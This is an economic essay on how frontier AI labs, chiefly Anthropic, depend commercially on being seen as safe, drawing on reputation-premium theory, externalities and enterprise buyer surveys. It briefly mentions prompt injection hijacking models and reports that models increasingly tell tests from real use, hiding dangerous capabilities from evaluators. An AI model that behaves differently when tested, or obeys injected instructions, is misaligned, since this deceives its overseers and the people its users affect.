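# How AI companies come to depend commercially on being seen as safe

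## Safety as a selling point: what AI companies claim and to whom

Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, compete on price and performance, and some of them also compete on safety. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has tied its name to safety more closely than any other. Its public claim to be more careful than its rivals helps it win customers, staff, investors and political support, so part of its income depends on people continuing to believe that claim. Anthropic acknowledged this dependence in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. It told investors that enterprises may choose Anthropic because of its "safety-focused positioning" and could leave if that perception erodes.

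Companies are legally liable for misstatements in a prospectus, and their lawyers tend to list every hazard they can think of, so a warning there shows little about how likely the harm is. Anthropic's warning does show that the company treats losing its reputation for carefulness as a financial risk. If carelessness would drive customers away, a company has a reason to be careful, but also to look careful, which costs less, and to keep quiet about anything that would make it look careless. Whether commercial dependence on being seen as safe makes a company safer is an open question, and the answer depends largely on what customers think they are buying.

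### What a frontier lab sells

A frontier lab sells the use of a trained model. Anthropic offers Claude in three tiers, according to inter.capital's *meet the father of claude*, an investor's guide to the company: Opus for complex reasoning and long tasks, Sonnet for most everyday traffic, and Haiku for cheap, high-volume work such as routing customer-support messages. The API, which lets a customer's software send requests to the model and receive answers, brings in more revenue than any other channel. API customers pay per token, a fragment of text usually shorter than a word, with no minimum commitment. Large enterprises can also contract directly with Anthropic, and individuals can subscribe to the Claude app.

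A consumer picks an AI app alone, pays a modest monthly fee and can cancel at any time. A business builds the model into its own products and records, where a bad answer may reach its customers, so its lawyers and security staff usually want a say before anyone signs. Each business account also matters more to the seller. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports, from the amended prospectus, that about 250 customers each brought Anthropic more than $10 million in the twelve months to September 2026. API customers don't commit to a minimum purchase, so many could move to a rival without breaking a contract. They would still have to rework and retest what they had built around Claude, which probably slows more departures than any contract term does.

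Consumers also respond to a company's position on safety, though perhaps more to the stance it takes than to the quality of its safeguards. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms for military use of Claude in early 2026, the standoff won over AI safety advocates and critics of President Trump. It helped drive a spike in usage that briefly put Claude at the top of the US App Store, according to Axios' *Anthropic's growing pains mount ahead of OpenAI showdown* (2026). Many of the new users were taking a side in the dispute, so the spike is weak evidence of what they thought of Claude's safeguards.

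### Two meanings of one word

"Safety" in this market means two things. Customer safety means protecting the buyer through reliable output, data security, legal compliance and the avoidance of embarrassing failures. A bank that uses Claude for its customer-service chat, for example, wants to know that the account details people type there will not leak. Third-party safety means protecting everyone else from harms ranging from misuse of a model to catastrophic accidents. A model that refuses to help someone make a biological weapon protects strangers, but the bank will never notice the refusal.

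Companies rarely separate protection against catastrophic risks from ordinary data security when they present themselves. On its Transparency Hub, a public summary of its voluntary commitments, Anthropic starts with its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it will have in place as its models grow more capable. The thresholds in that policy concern chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research. Further down the same page are single sign-on, audit logs, role-based permissions and a promise to keep customers' content confidential. One list of techniques for assessing "catastrophic and non-catastrophic risks" includes threat modelling, attempts to break the model's defences, and a certificate that appeals to purchasing departments, under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems. Anthropic does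 all of these things, so the arrangement isn't dishonest, but a reader who came for either the audit logs or the bioweapons policy can easily leave with a general impression that the company is careful.

Some safety measures protect both the buyer and other people. Anthropic's hub mentions research on resisting prompt injection, an attack in which instructions hidden in a document or web page hijack the model. Resistance protects the buyer's data and anyone else the hijacked model could reach. Other measures protect other people but create extra work for the buyer. Anthropic restricts the use of its models for finding software vulnerabilities because attackers want that ability, so defenders who want it for legitimate work have to apply through a verification programme.

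The meaning of the prospectus warning depends on which kind of safety customers care about. If they want customer safety, Anthropic could loosen its safeguards against catastrophic misuse and lose hardly any of them, provided the data stayed secure and the answers stayed good. If they care about third-party safety for its own sake, loosening those safeguards would lose it sales. The most realistic case may lie in between, where a buyer with no view on bioweapons may still reason that a company that is careful about them is careful about everything. That buyer is relying on a hunch about the company's character, which can collapse quickly after a scandal but can also survive many quiet policy changes.

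### Who is listening

AI companies make safety claims to four groups, each of which can withhold something the companies need. Customers can decline to buy, and investors can refuse capital or supply it only at a lower share price. Staff can refuse to work for them, and governments can deny them contracts, permissions and favorable laws.

Investors tend to judge harm to other people by what it would cost the company. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst named Rolfes called safety "central to its brand" and advised treating rogue AI as an operational risk that would appear as legal liability, tighter regulation, slower deployments or damage to enterprise trust. Anthropic wrote its prospectus for investors, and readers disagreed about its warnings. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, thought it contained perhaps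 the wildest risk disclosures any company had made before going public. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complained that it mentioned existential risk only briefly and that Anthropic wanted to "sound as much as possible like a normal company". Both have a point, since the warnings are extraordinary for a prospectus but mild compared with what Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publishes under his own name.

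Staff matter because the people who can build these models are scarce and many of them joined Anthropic for its mission. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) describes leaving a job running an internal research infrastructure team, partly because of lost confidence that Anthropic's existence made the world better off, but says that few people leave. The stock market listing has given employees a second reason to watch the company's reputation, which now affects the value of their shares. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) puts employees' combined equity at an estimated $232 billion, so an engineer who argues for delaying a release may now lose money by doing so.

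The audiences also watch one another, so a stance that pleases one can drive away another. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon brought in consumers, but Nolan reports that the company told investors the dispute could lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra contractual protections.

The people whom third-party safety is supposed to protect are missing from all this. They buy nothing from Anthropic and have nothing to withhold from it, unless they are also customers, shareholders, employees or voters. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the company says little there about risks to everyone else, and proposes a second prospectus to cover them. The imbalance is unsurprising, since a prospectus exists to inform investors, but it fairly reflects whose losses the market takes into account without outside intervention.

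### Where Anthropic came from

Anthropic's safety position is older than its products. In 2016 Dario Amodei, then at Google, co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper on the unpredictable behaviour of neural networks, and several of his co-authors later worked with him at OpenAI, according to Contrary Research. OpenAI, which had started as a nonprofit, announced a "capped-profit" structure in 2019 that would let it pay returns to investors, and took $1 billion from Microsoft later that year. Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, according to the blog post *Anthropic confidentially files S-1 with SEC*. The company released its first Claude model in March 2023 and its first Responsible Scaling Policy that September.

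Anthropic's founders chose an unusual legal form, the public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Its directors must weigh shareholders' interests along with those of people its conduct materially affects and its stated purpose, the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit. The cover of the company's prospectus presents this structure as consistent with its commitment to AI safety, so the corporate form is part of its pitch. A trust whose members have no financial stake can elect a majority of the board, within limits. On November 19, 2026, Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq in the largest share offering on record. Amodei told the audience there that "an obsession with safety and public benefit" had been in the company's DNA from the start, NPR reported.

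### The race to the top

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives Anthropic's standard explanation of why people who worry that AI could be catastrophic would build and sell it. He argues that declining to build AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be reckless. Anthropic has therefore tried to prove that a careful developer can also succeed commercially. It has also tried to start what Amodei calls a "race to the top", in which its rivals compete over safety as they already do over price and performance.

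The argument for having a careful company at the frontier assumes that the danger of AI is not fixed in advance. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that whether someone can misuse a model depends on the safeguards its developer installs, and that whether people lose control of it depends on how carefully the developer trains it, inspects it and, if something looks wrong, holds it back. If he is right, it matters a great deal which companies lead. The argument also assumes that rivals have a reason to copy a careful company if it wins their customers and best researchers, whereas its bankruptcy would teach them to avoid care. Commercial success brings political influence too. The pseudonymous CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, considers the strategy "deeply flawed" overall, but lists policy influence among the arguments in the company's favour and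 grants that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. Amodei also cites the company's conduct, saying in October 2026 that it had held back its Mythos model for four months and had turned away firms under Chinese control, according to Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*.

The opposing view, which Zarkesh argues, accepts most of these premises. But if Anthropic's people believe that their company is more likely than its competitors to do good, they have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, and compromises on safety that keep it ahead become easier to justify. Zarkesh sees this in the company's history. Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then planned to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to regard pushing it forward as desirable. This argument is more troubling than the usual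 complaint about profit because the compromises come from sincere belief and don't require greed.

The usual complaint also has some force. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, but adds that Amodei's company, Anthropic, is winning that race. Having succeeded, the company is obliged to keep succeeding. As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. A company with that plan is selling speed as well as care. Mowshowitz also concludes from the filing that Anthropic will not slow the frontier on its own and wants the whole industry to do it together. A few weeks later, at the Nasdaq, Amodei promised that Anthropic would pace its training and deployment, "taking as long as is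 necessary" to be confident in its systems. This promise is easiest to reconcile with Mowshowitz's reading if it means checking each system before moving on, which is less than the general slowdown Amodei had called for in September.

Both sides expect Anthropic to stay near the front. They disagree about what rivals will copy and whether Anthropic would give up its place if safety required it. The optimistic case also depends on buyers being able to see how safe a product is for third parties and being willing to pay for that safety. If buyers mostly reward capability and customer safety, the labs may well compete on features like audit logs without making their products safer for third parties.

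Anthropic's rivals also talk about safety, each in its own way. OpenAI's 2018 charter commits it to making advanced AI benefit all of humanity, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in November 2026 that the race between developers was "a bad thing" and called for more caution, NPR reported. Google describes its approach as "bold and responsible" and has published a Frontier Safety Framework, its counterpart to Anthropic's scaling policy, since 2024. Microsoft has leaned towards customer safety, promising in 2023 to defend commercial customers against copyright lawsuits over the output of its AI products. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg argued in 2024 that releasing models openly is safer because outsiders can inspect them, although a year later the company published a framework under which it might withhold the most dangerous ones. Elon Musk launched xAI in 2023 on the theory that a curious,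 truth-seeking AI would be the safest kind. Both Musk and Altman responded favourably to Amodei's call to slow down, as Karpf notes. That is weak evidence of a race to the top, because welcoming a proposal doesn't commit a company to anything. A published framework is slightly stronger evidence, since outsiders can quote it back at the company, and a delayed release is stronger still, since it costs the company money.

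## When a reputation for safety disciplines a company, and when it does not

A company that buyers trust can make extra money for a while by delivering less than it promised, because its costs fall and it can keep charging the same price until buyers find out. A reputation for safety restrains a lab only if doing this would be unprofitable overall. Around 1980, economists worked out when it is profitable for sellers of ordinary goods whose promises no court would enforce.

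### The premium that keeps a seller honest

Klein and Leffler's *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981) shows that, to stay honest, a seller needs a price above its costs, which gives it a continuing profit that it would forfeit by cheating. In their model, buyers cannot judge quality before they pay, but they tell one another everything, so a seller that cheats one customer loses them all. Under perfect competition, the price only just covers the cost of making a good product, so the seller gives up no extra profit by losing its customers. The seller therefore cheats, buyers expect this and refuse to pay for quality, and nobody makes the good product. Klein and Leffler compare the extra payment needed to prevent cheating to "protection money". The extra profit that a seller earns because buyers trust it is its reputation premium.

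To find how large the premium must be, let P be the premium per year, S the yearly saving from cutting quality, and r the discount rate, at which the company marks down future income. An honest seller earns P every year. A cheat earns P + S this year and then loses its customers. Cheating gains S once but gives up P a year from next year on, a permanent stream worth P/r today. (At a discount rate of 10%, a dollar a year forever is worth ten dollars now.) Honesty is at least as profitable as cheating if P/r is at least S, or equivalently if P is at least r × S. Klein and Leffler's version is more complicated because their cheat also expands its output while the price is high, but it reduces to this if output stays fixed. Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, adds that the premium repays sellers for the cost of building their reputation.

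So far buyers always find out. In the working paper that preceded the article, Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, allowed for flaws that buyers may miss, and found that halving the chance of detection doubles the premium needed. A seller may also keep some of its trusting customers after a scandal. Let d be the chance that buyers find out about a year of cutting corners, and f the share of the premium that the seller then loses for good. The expected loss is d × f × P/r, and the seller keeps its promise if

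P ≥ r × S / (d × f)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab could save $2 billion a year by cutting its safety work and discounts the future at 10%.

| Chance that buyers find out (d) | Share of premium lost (f) | Premium needed per year |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | $0.2 billion |
| 100% | 20% | $1 billion |
| 10% | 100% | $2 billion |
| 10% | 20% | $10 billion |

The effects of weak detection and weak punishment multiply, so a lab in the bottom row needs fifty times the premium of a lab in the top row to have the same incentive to be honest. Even if its reputation earns it $5 billion a year, the bottom-row lab still profits from cutting safety work.

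The $10 billion rises to about $26 billion if customers who leave come back after five years. Growth lowers it because, as Klein and Leffler point out, a growing company has more future business to lose. If the premium would grow by 5% a year, $5 billion would be enough, which favours labs whose sales are rising fast. But a seller with no future business to protect will cheat at any premium. If everyone knows the date of a seller's last sale, buyers expect it to cheat then and won't pay for quality. The seller then has nothing to lose by cheating on the sale before that, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier sale. Uncertainty about the date can prevent this. A lab that may run out of money, or that expects the race for advanced AI to be over in a few years, is probably closer to this problem than a maker of washing machines.

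The premium need not show up as reported profit. Anthropic ran an operating loss in the third quarter of 2026, but it still has a premium if it would lose more money without its customers' trust. Klein and Leffler also treat money sunk into assets with no other use as a kind of collateral, since the seller can recover it only through future sales. Much of what a lab spends on training models is probably of this kind, so a lab could lose a great deal by breaking a promise, but only if customers notice and care.

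Klein and Leffler assume that managers want only wealth and do not value honesty for its own sake. Many of Anthropic's staff joined for its mission, and some would presumably protect safety even if it lost the company money. The condition describes how far the market would support them, and what commercial incentive to protect safety would remain if their resolve weakened.

### What buyers cannot see

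A credence good is one whose quality buyers can't be sure of even after using it. A shopper can check the colour of a shirt before paying and learns the taste of a hamburger by eating it, but someone who pays for a car repair may never know whether the car needed it. Shapiro gives safety features as an example of an attribute that buyers struggle to detect after purchase. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea of credence goods to AI models, whose buyers rely on benchmark scores as proxies for capabilities they cannot assess directly.

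This fits some of what a lab sells better than the rest. A software company soon learns whether the code Claude writes runs, and it may learn within months whether the model leaks data. But third-party safety is close to a pure credence good, because customers would see no change in their service if Anthropic halved its work on protecting third parties. So d is low for this kind of safety, even when the buyer is large, careful and well advised.

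Specialists outside the company also have trouble judging how safe its models are. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to produce, lists things that developers know and others often don't, including what safety problems arose during development and how a model performed in internal tests. Outside testing can partly substitute for this information, but it has become less reliable because models now more often distinguish a test from real use. A dangerous capability can therefore go unnoticed before release.

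Even when harm occurs, people may be unable to trace it to the company responsible. Klein and Leffler note that if buyers cannot tell which firm made a bad product, the whole industry loses future sales. The same could easily happen with misuse of AI. If investigators never learn which chatbot an attacker consulted, every lab's reputation suffers a little, and the careless lab bears only part of the damage.

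The outlook is better if some buyers can judge quality even though most cannot. *Quality-Ensuring Profits*, a later paper in the same tradition, shows that a few discerning customers can be enough to keep quality up, because the seller wants to retain their business.

It also shows that quality can stay high if every buyer spots flaws some of the time. Large customers employ security staff, and a lab that can't tell which of them will test for data leaks has to prevent leaks for everyone. The same mechanism would protect third parties from bioweapons only if some customers tested a lab's bioweapons safeguards and switched labs when the safeguards failed, which few businesses have an obvious reason to do.

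Public benchmarks could assess safety on customers' behalf, provided they measured the right things. Dave and colleagues simulated a market of six AI providers whose customers consult published scores. Late in a run, as organisations become a larger share of customers, the benchmarks give safety less weight than customers' needs do, so a provider that follows the scores invests in a mix that doesn't match those needs. The researchers set the customers' needs by hand and offer the simulation as a source of hypotheses, so it illustrates how scores could mislead without measuring how much they do.

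### Whose loss it is

If everyone does find out, how much business the company loses depends on whether it harmed people it needs. Studies of corporate misconduct give some idea of how much this changes f.

Karpoff, Lee and Martin, in *The cost to firms of cooking the books*, examined all 585 companies that the US Securities and Exchange Commission pursued for financial misrepresentation between 1978 and 2002. Legal penalties averaged $23.5 million per company, and the reputational loss was more than seven and a half times as large. To calculate that loss, the researchers took the fall in each company's market value, subtracted the parts due to correcting the inflated accounts and to legal penalties, and attributed the rest to worse terms from investors, customers and suppliers. According to a University of Washington summary, for each dollar by which a company had inflated its value, it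 lost that dollar and a further $3.08, of which $2.71 was lost reputation and $0.36 was legal penalties. The term "lost reputation" comes from Karpoff and Lott (1993), in *The Reputational Penalty Firms Bear from Committing Criminal Fraud*.

By contrast, Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that companies that broke environmental laws lost only about as much market value as the legal penalties cost them, which left little to attribute to reputation. Their sample held 478 violations from 1980 to 2000, according to a summary of the study by the asset manager Mirova, also titled *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*. They measured unusual share price movements over two days around the first press report, and had documented fines for 148 of the cases. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties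 for environmental violations*, repeated the analysis and confirmed it, and also found no significant reputational penalty on average in newer data.

The most likely explanation is that a company must keep dealing with the people it defrauded, or with others who fear the same treatment, whereas the people downstream of a factory seldom buy from it. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo) describes the same pattern in earlier research, which found small and insignificant reputational losses when the victims were the public at large. In the formula, an f near zero makes the required premium impossibly large. Legal penalties still gave polluters a reason to behave, but *Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs* (Lott, Karpoff and Rankine, 1999) found those penalties highly variable and hard to predict.

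Harm to third parties from an AI company resembles pollution more than fraud, but the comparison probably understates what Anthropic has at stake. Most polluters in these samples presumably didn't sell themselves as clean, whereas Anthropic sells itself as careful, so a failure that harmed only outsiders could still put off its customers. Investors also respond to how companies treat outsiders. Flammer (2013) found that the stock market reacted positively when companies announced eco-friendly initiatives such as recycling programmes. That is encouraging, although the market was rewarding announcements, which are easier to make than to carry out. I would not put a number on f from this evidence.

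 For a company with Anthropic's brand, f plausibly lies well above the polluters' figure and well below the fraudsters'.

### Competition among the firms that use the model

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market closer to Anthropic's, with one provider licensing its model to several competing firms. The running example is a group of travel agencies that use a chatbot for customer service. If the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers.

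The provider first decides how much to spend on making the model safer. Each firm then bargains separately with the provider over the fee. Next, the firms choose how much safety training to add, perhaps with their own data. Finally, they compete for customers by deciding how much to produce. Everyone maximises profit at each step, given what has already happened.

Competition gives the firms a strong reason to invest in safety. An agency with a safer chatbot pays for fewer accidents, so its costs fall and it can take business from its rivals. The industry as a whole doesn't gain from this shift in business, so firms spend more on safety than they would if they agreed to maximise their joint profit. With five firms whose services are halfway between unrelated and identical, Tsoy's formulas imply that a firm values a cut in its own costs at about 2.3 times what that cut is worth to the industry.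 But more competition doesn't always mean more safety, because it also shrinks each firm's profits, and a firm with less business at stake gains less from preventing accidents.

The provider has weaker incentives because it pays for its safety work before the bargaining begins and then shares the resulting value with the firms. A provider that charges flat subscriptions and captures half of the gains invests less than half of what would maximise the industry's profit, as long as the firms would still add some training of their own. The firms would be better off if they jointly paid it to do more, but they don't because each negotiates alone. Fierce competition among the firms can push the provider's investment back up, so Tsoy concludes only that the provider may underinvest. A modest increase in the provider's effort may also leave the final product exactly as safe as before, because the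 firms cut their own spending in response.

In an appendix, Tsoy finds that competition between providers lowers fees but doesn't change safety investment. This counts somewhat against Amodei's race to the top, but doesn't refute it, because the providers in Tsoy's model have no reputation for safety to compete over. Tsoy also assumes that accidents cost the provider nothing directly, which is the opposite of what Anthropic told its investors. When Tsoy makes the provider liable for accidents, safety investment rises if safety training can prevent most of the added cost. Reputational losses from accidents would probably have a similar effect.

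A larger limitation is that Tsoy's model leaves out catastrophic risk. It covers lower-impact errors whose frequency falls smoothly as developers train on more data. The travel agency cares about those errors because its own customers suffer them. Tsoy thus gives a good reason to expect that the market will pay for customer safety, though not always enough of it. In this model, harm to people who aren't customers affects a firm's decisions only if it leads to a fine or damages the firm's reputation.

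### Costs that fall on outsiders

Economists call a cost that falls on people outside a transaction an externality, and they expect markets to produce too much of what causes it. Bengio and colleagues describe AI risk in these terms, arguing that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. One of their examples is a system that lets people create sexual images of someone without that person's consent. The victim suffers psychological and social harm that isn't reflected in the developer's accounts or the price the user pays.

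Competition makes the problem worse by raising S. Bengio and colleagues point out that a lab that delays a release for more testing pays for the tests and may also lose market share to a less cautious rival. In the invented example, if lost sales raised the saving from cutting safety from $2 billion to $6 billion, the required premium would triple, from $10 billion to $30 billion. Several leading developers have adopted common safety measures anyway, but Bengio and colleagues see limited evidence on how well these work over the long term. They are also unsure whether existing liability law can offset the pressure to cut safety.

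Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, grants that labs may have some profit motive for safety, if the market demands it or they fear costly regulation, but thinks that fierce competition may distort their calculations. Every lab might prefer that all labs be careful, yet each still gains by moving faster than the others. Felstead proposes that labs cooperate, including through joint safety testing and agreed pauses, though US competition law may discourage this. If Felstead is right, one company's good reputation is a poor substitute for an agreement that also binds its rivals.

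The labs' research offers a rough check on where commercial incentives lead. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. The largest group, 39%, concerned better ways of training models on human feedback, which also makes chatbots more helpful and less likely to offend. No papers covered the risks of AI systems interacting with one another, and one covered building small deceptive models to study them. Delaney, Guest and Williams expected companies to have little incentive to do more in either area. The count is more than two years old and omits unpublished work. Another large group, the 24% of papers on how models work internally, is harder to explain by what customers wanted at the time. The companies' values, which the analysis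 deliberately left out, may explain some of that work.

### Would a catastrophe ruin the seller too?

Defenders of the market reply that a catastrophe that investigators traced to one lab would destroy that lab, so f would be 100% and the owners would have every reason to prevent it, whoever the victims were.

The reply is somewhat persuasive, and becomes more so as labs become more valuable. A lab worth $1 trillion might be able to save $2 billion this year by cutting its work on catastrophic risks. If the cut raises the chance of ruin by more than 0.2 percentage points, the owners' expected loss exceeds the saving, and they should not make the cut even if they care only about money.

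But the owners cannot lose more than the company is worth. If the same catastrophe would do $20 trillion of damage to everyone else, the cut harms society on balance once it adds just 0.01 percentage points to the risk. If the added risk is between 0.01 and 0.2 points, the owners still gain on average, but the public loses more than they gain. Nobody can measure the risk of an unprecedented event that finely, so the decision rests on the judgement of people who profit from a low estimate.

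Extinction is the extreme case. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, quotes an anonymous respondent who observes that developers could earn trillions of dollars from AI powerful enough to automate the economy, but nobody would hold them liable if it killed everyone instead. The respondent calls this "privatized profits but socialized harms". The people who run a lab would die too, which gives them a personal motive for caution apart from reputation. How strongly that motive restrains them depends on how likely they think the disaster is, so the lab that goes ahead will tend to be the most optimistic one.

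The same respondent points out that recklessness at any one developer threatens the employees of all the others. Slowing down therefore only partly protects a lab. If its leaders believe that a rival would cause a catastrophe anyway, they may conclude that caution would not help, or that staying ahead is safer.

The threat of ruin works best against accidents that investigators can trace to one model and that leave customers, courts and journalists able to respond. If an attacker used several chatbots to plan an attack, it could be hard to establish which of them had made a difference to it.

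## What business customers weigh when they choose an AI supplier

A reputation for safety can restrain a lab only if customers check how safe the lab is, or would at least leave if they heard it had been careless. Large companies are the most likely to check because they have lawyers and security staff.

### From trial to renewal

When a bank starts looking for an AI model to answer its customers' questions, some of its employees are probably already using one. Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025), in *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*, surveyed about 500 US decision-makers for Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. They estimate that 27% of spending on AI applications comes through products that individual users take up first, compared with 7% for ordinary software. Counting staff who pay for a chatbot with their own cards may bring the AI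 share close to 40%. The bank's programmers may well have a favourite model, chosen for how well it writes code, before the purchasing department starts comparing suppliers.

The bank then draws up a shortlist. *Your enterprise customers don't know how to buy AI* (Yen, 2026) describes a survey of 123 senior operators, a third of whom named lack of time to research and test new tools as their main obstacle. Yen runs a venture firm that invests in companies selling AI to businesses. Buyers who lack this time rely on referrals from people they trust. A supplier's general reputation for carefulness could help at this stage, since buyers can consider it without doing any research.

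Customers then run a trial. Yen's respondents wanted to see a product work on their own messy data before they committed, and they tolerated almost no errors in finance, law or compliance. The bank might run a few thousand old enquiries through each model and have staff mark the answers, while other staff try to trick the model into revealing somebody's balance. This tests customer safety directly and fairly well, but not third-party safety.

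The bank's security team asks where its data will go, who can read it and which certificates the supplier holds. The team may also read the system card, a lab's report on its tests of a new model. System cards from frontier labs usually cover dangerous capabilities as well as reliability, so the bank sees evidence about safety for third parties, though it has no minimum standard for that evidence to meet. *How Anthropic's safety obsession became enterprise AI's killer feature*, an article on the technology news site VentureBeat, compares Anthropic's 153-page card for Claude Opus 4.5 with OpenAI's 60-page card for GPT-5. It values the longer card for making "procurement conversations" possible.

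The lawyers then negotiate terms. A data retention clause fixes how long the supplier keeps the bank's prompts and the model's answers. An indemnity is a promise to cover the bank's losses if, for example, a copyright holder sues it over something the model wrote. Exit rights set out how the bank can end the contract and what then happens to its data. These terms all protect the bank. The contract protects third parties mainly through use restrictions, which bind the bank, not the supplier. Wanting to keep prompts to look for misuse can even count against a supplier.

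Finally, somebody has to approve the purchase, and this check is often weaker than it looks on paper. Quinn, in *Are Tech Leaders Prioritising AI Speed Over Safety?*, reports that in a poll of 500 technology-sector leaders by the accounting and consulting firm EY, only half of the firms let their ethics and governance leaders halt an unsafe AI project. According to Gonzalez (2026), in *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance*, EY also found that 47% of AI decision-makers know their own organisation has bypassed its governance processes to deploy AI faster. Haste would also help to explain why, according to Tully and colleagues, 47% of AI deals reach production once an organisation commits to exploring a product, against 25% for ordinary software. They think that AI proves its value fast enough to "short-circuit standard procurement processes".

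The bank can reconsider its choice of supplier when the contract comes up for renewal, or at any time if it pays by the token. By then it knows roughly how often the model gave wrong answers and whether any data leaked. Many of Yen's respondents doubted they would renew even tools they used daily, yet about 70% did not measure what AI was doing for them. Renewals must therefore rest partly on impressions, so the supplier's reputation can influence the decision again. But unless a scandal has made the news, the bank knows no more about the supplier's third-party safety than it did when it signed.

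### What buyers say

The 2024 Menlo report, as quoted by the software developer Willison (2024), listed "security and safety considerations" first among organisations' reasons for moving to a new model. By mid-2025, performance had overtaken safety. Menlo Ventures (2025) surveyed 150 technical decision-makers at large enterprises and start-ups between June 30 and July 10, and concluded that they switch for performance, not price. heise's *Changing of the guard* gives the survey's percentages.

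| Reason for switching | 2024 | Mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security | 46% ("security and safety") | 22% ("security and compliance") |
| Price | 44% | 36% |
| Performance | 42% | 61% |

By 2025 the option's label no longer included the word "safety", so it is hard to know how far opinion moved. Respondents could evidently give more than one reason, since each year's figures add up to more than 100%, and in 2024 only four points separated first place from third. Neither year's wording separates the risk of a data leak from the risk of a bioweapon. Because "security" and "compliance" appeared beside it, most respondents presumably took the option to mean their own protection.

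The venture capital firm a16z, which has invested in OpenAI, runs a rival survey. For *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026) questioned 100 executives at companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. A vendor picked the executives from its own database, so the sample isn't random and may lean towards companies that are ahead with AI.

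Trust comes up often in the answers, but seldom in a way that favours Anthropic. When an established supplier offered a suitable product, 65% of respondents preferred it, citing trust, easier integration and simpler procurement. This mainly benefits Microsoft. Reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, earned more trust because respondents found them accurate and explainable. About 80% were comfortable having a lab host its models for them directly, up from about 40% in March 2024. The trust these executives describe is confidence in a product and in how a supplier handles their data. That confidence has also grown for OpenAI, so it gives Anthropic no obvious edge.

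EY sells advice on managing AI risk, so it gains when executives worry about that risk. In December, EY (2026) announced that senior leaders would accept higher overheads and slower rollouts to secure their data, govern autonomous systems and depend less on any single vendor. This seems to conflict with the poll Quinn describes, in which 85% agreed that speed to market mattered more than exhaustive vetting. The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because the two polls covered different groups and people tend to agree with any statement a pollster reads to them.

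Many companies that use AI probably do not audit how well their supplier protects people outside the company, judging by how little control they report having over their own AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own. EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026) covers a survey of 1,754 business and government leaders that EY ran with Oxford Economics. Of those surveyed, 41% said their organisation let AI agents make or approve material decisions. Only 6% said it could monitor most or all of its agents, detect failures and recover from them.

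### What buyers do

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which their choices show. The difference matters here because executives can praise safety in a survey without giving anything up, and few would tell a pollster that security doesn't interest them.

The passage that Willison quoted mentions both security and model performance. Just before listing security as the top motive, Menlo reported that Anthropic had doubled its share of the enterprise market, from 12% to 24%, as some companies moved from OpenAI's GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet "when the new model became state-of ...".

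Tully and colleagues at Menlo, an investor in Anthropic, put Anthropic's share of enterprise spending on language models at 40% in 2025, against 27% for OpenAI. They attribute the rise in Anthropic's share mainly to its dominance in coding, where they estimate its share at 54%, against 21% for OpenAI. Wang and colleagues at a16z, an investor in OpenAI, found OpenAI ahead, with about 56% of spending in their sample. The two samples also differed, since Menlo included start-ups while a16z looked only at very large firms.

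The two investors agree on the reason for Anthropic's gains. Executives in the a16z survey consistently cited rapid improvement in its models since late 2024, especially for software development and data analysis. This agreement is better evidence than either market-share figure, because Menlo had a reason to credit safety instead. Menlo profits if people believe that Anthropic has an advantage that rivals can't easily copy, and a reputation for safety would be a more convincing example than a lead in coding, which a rival's next release could erase.

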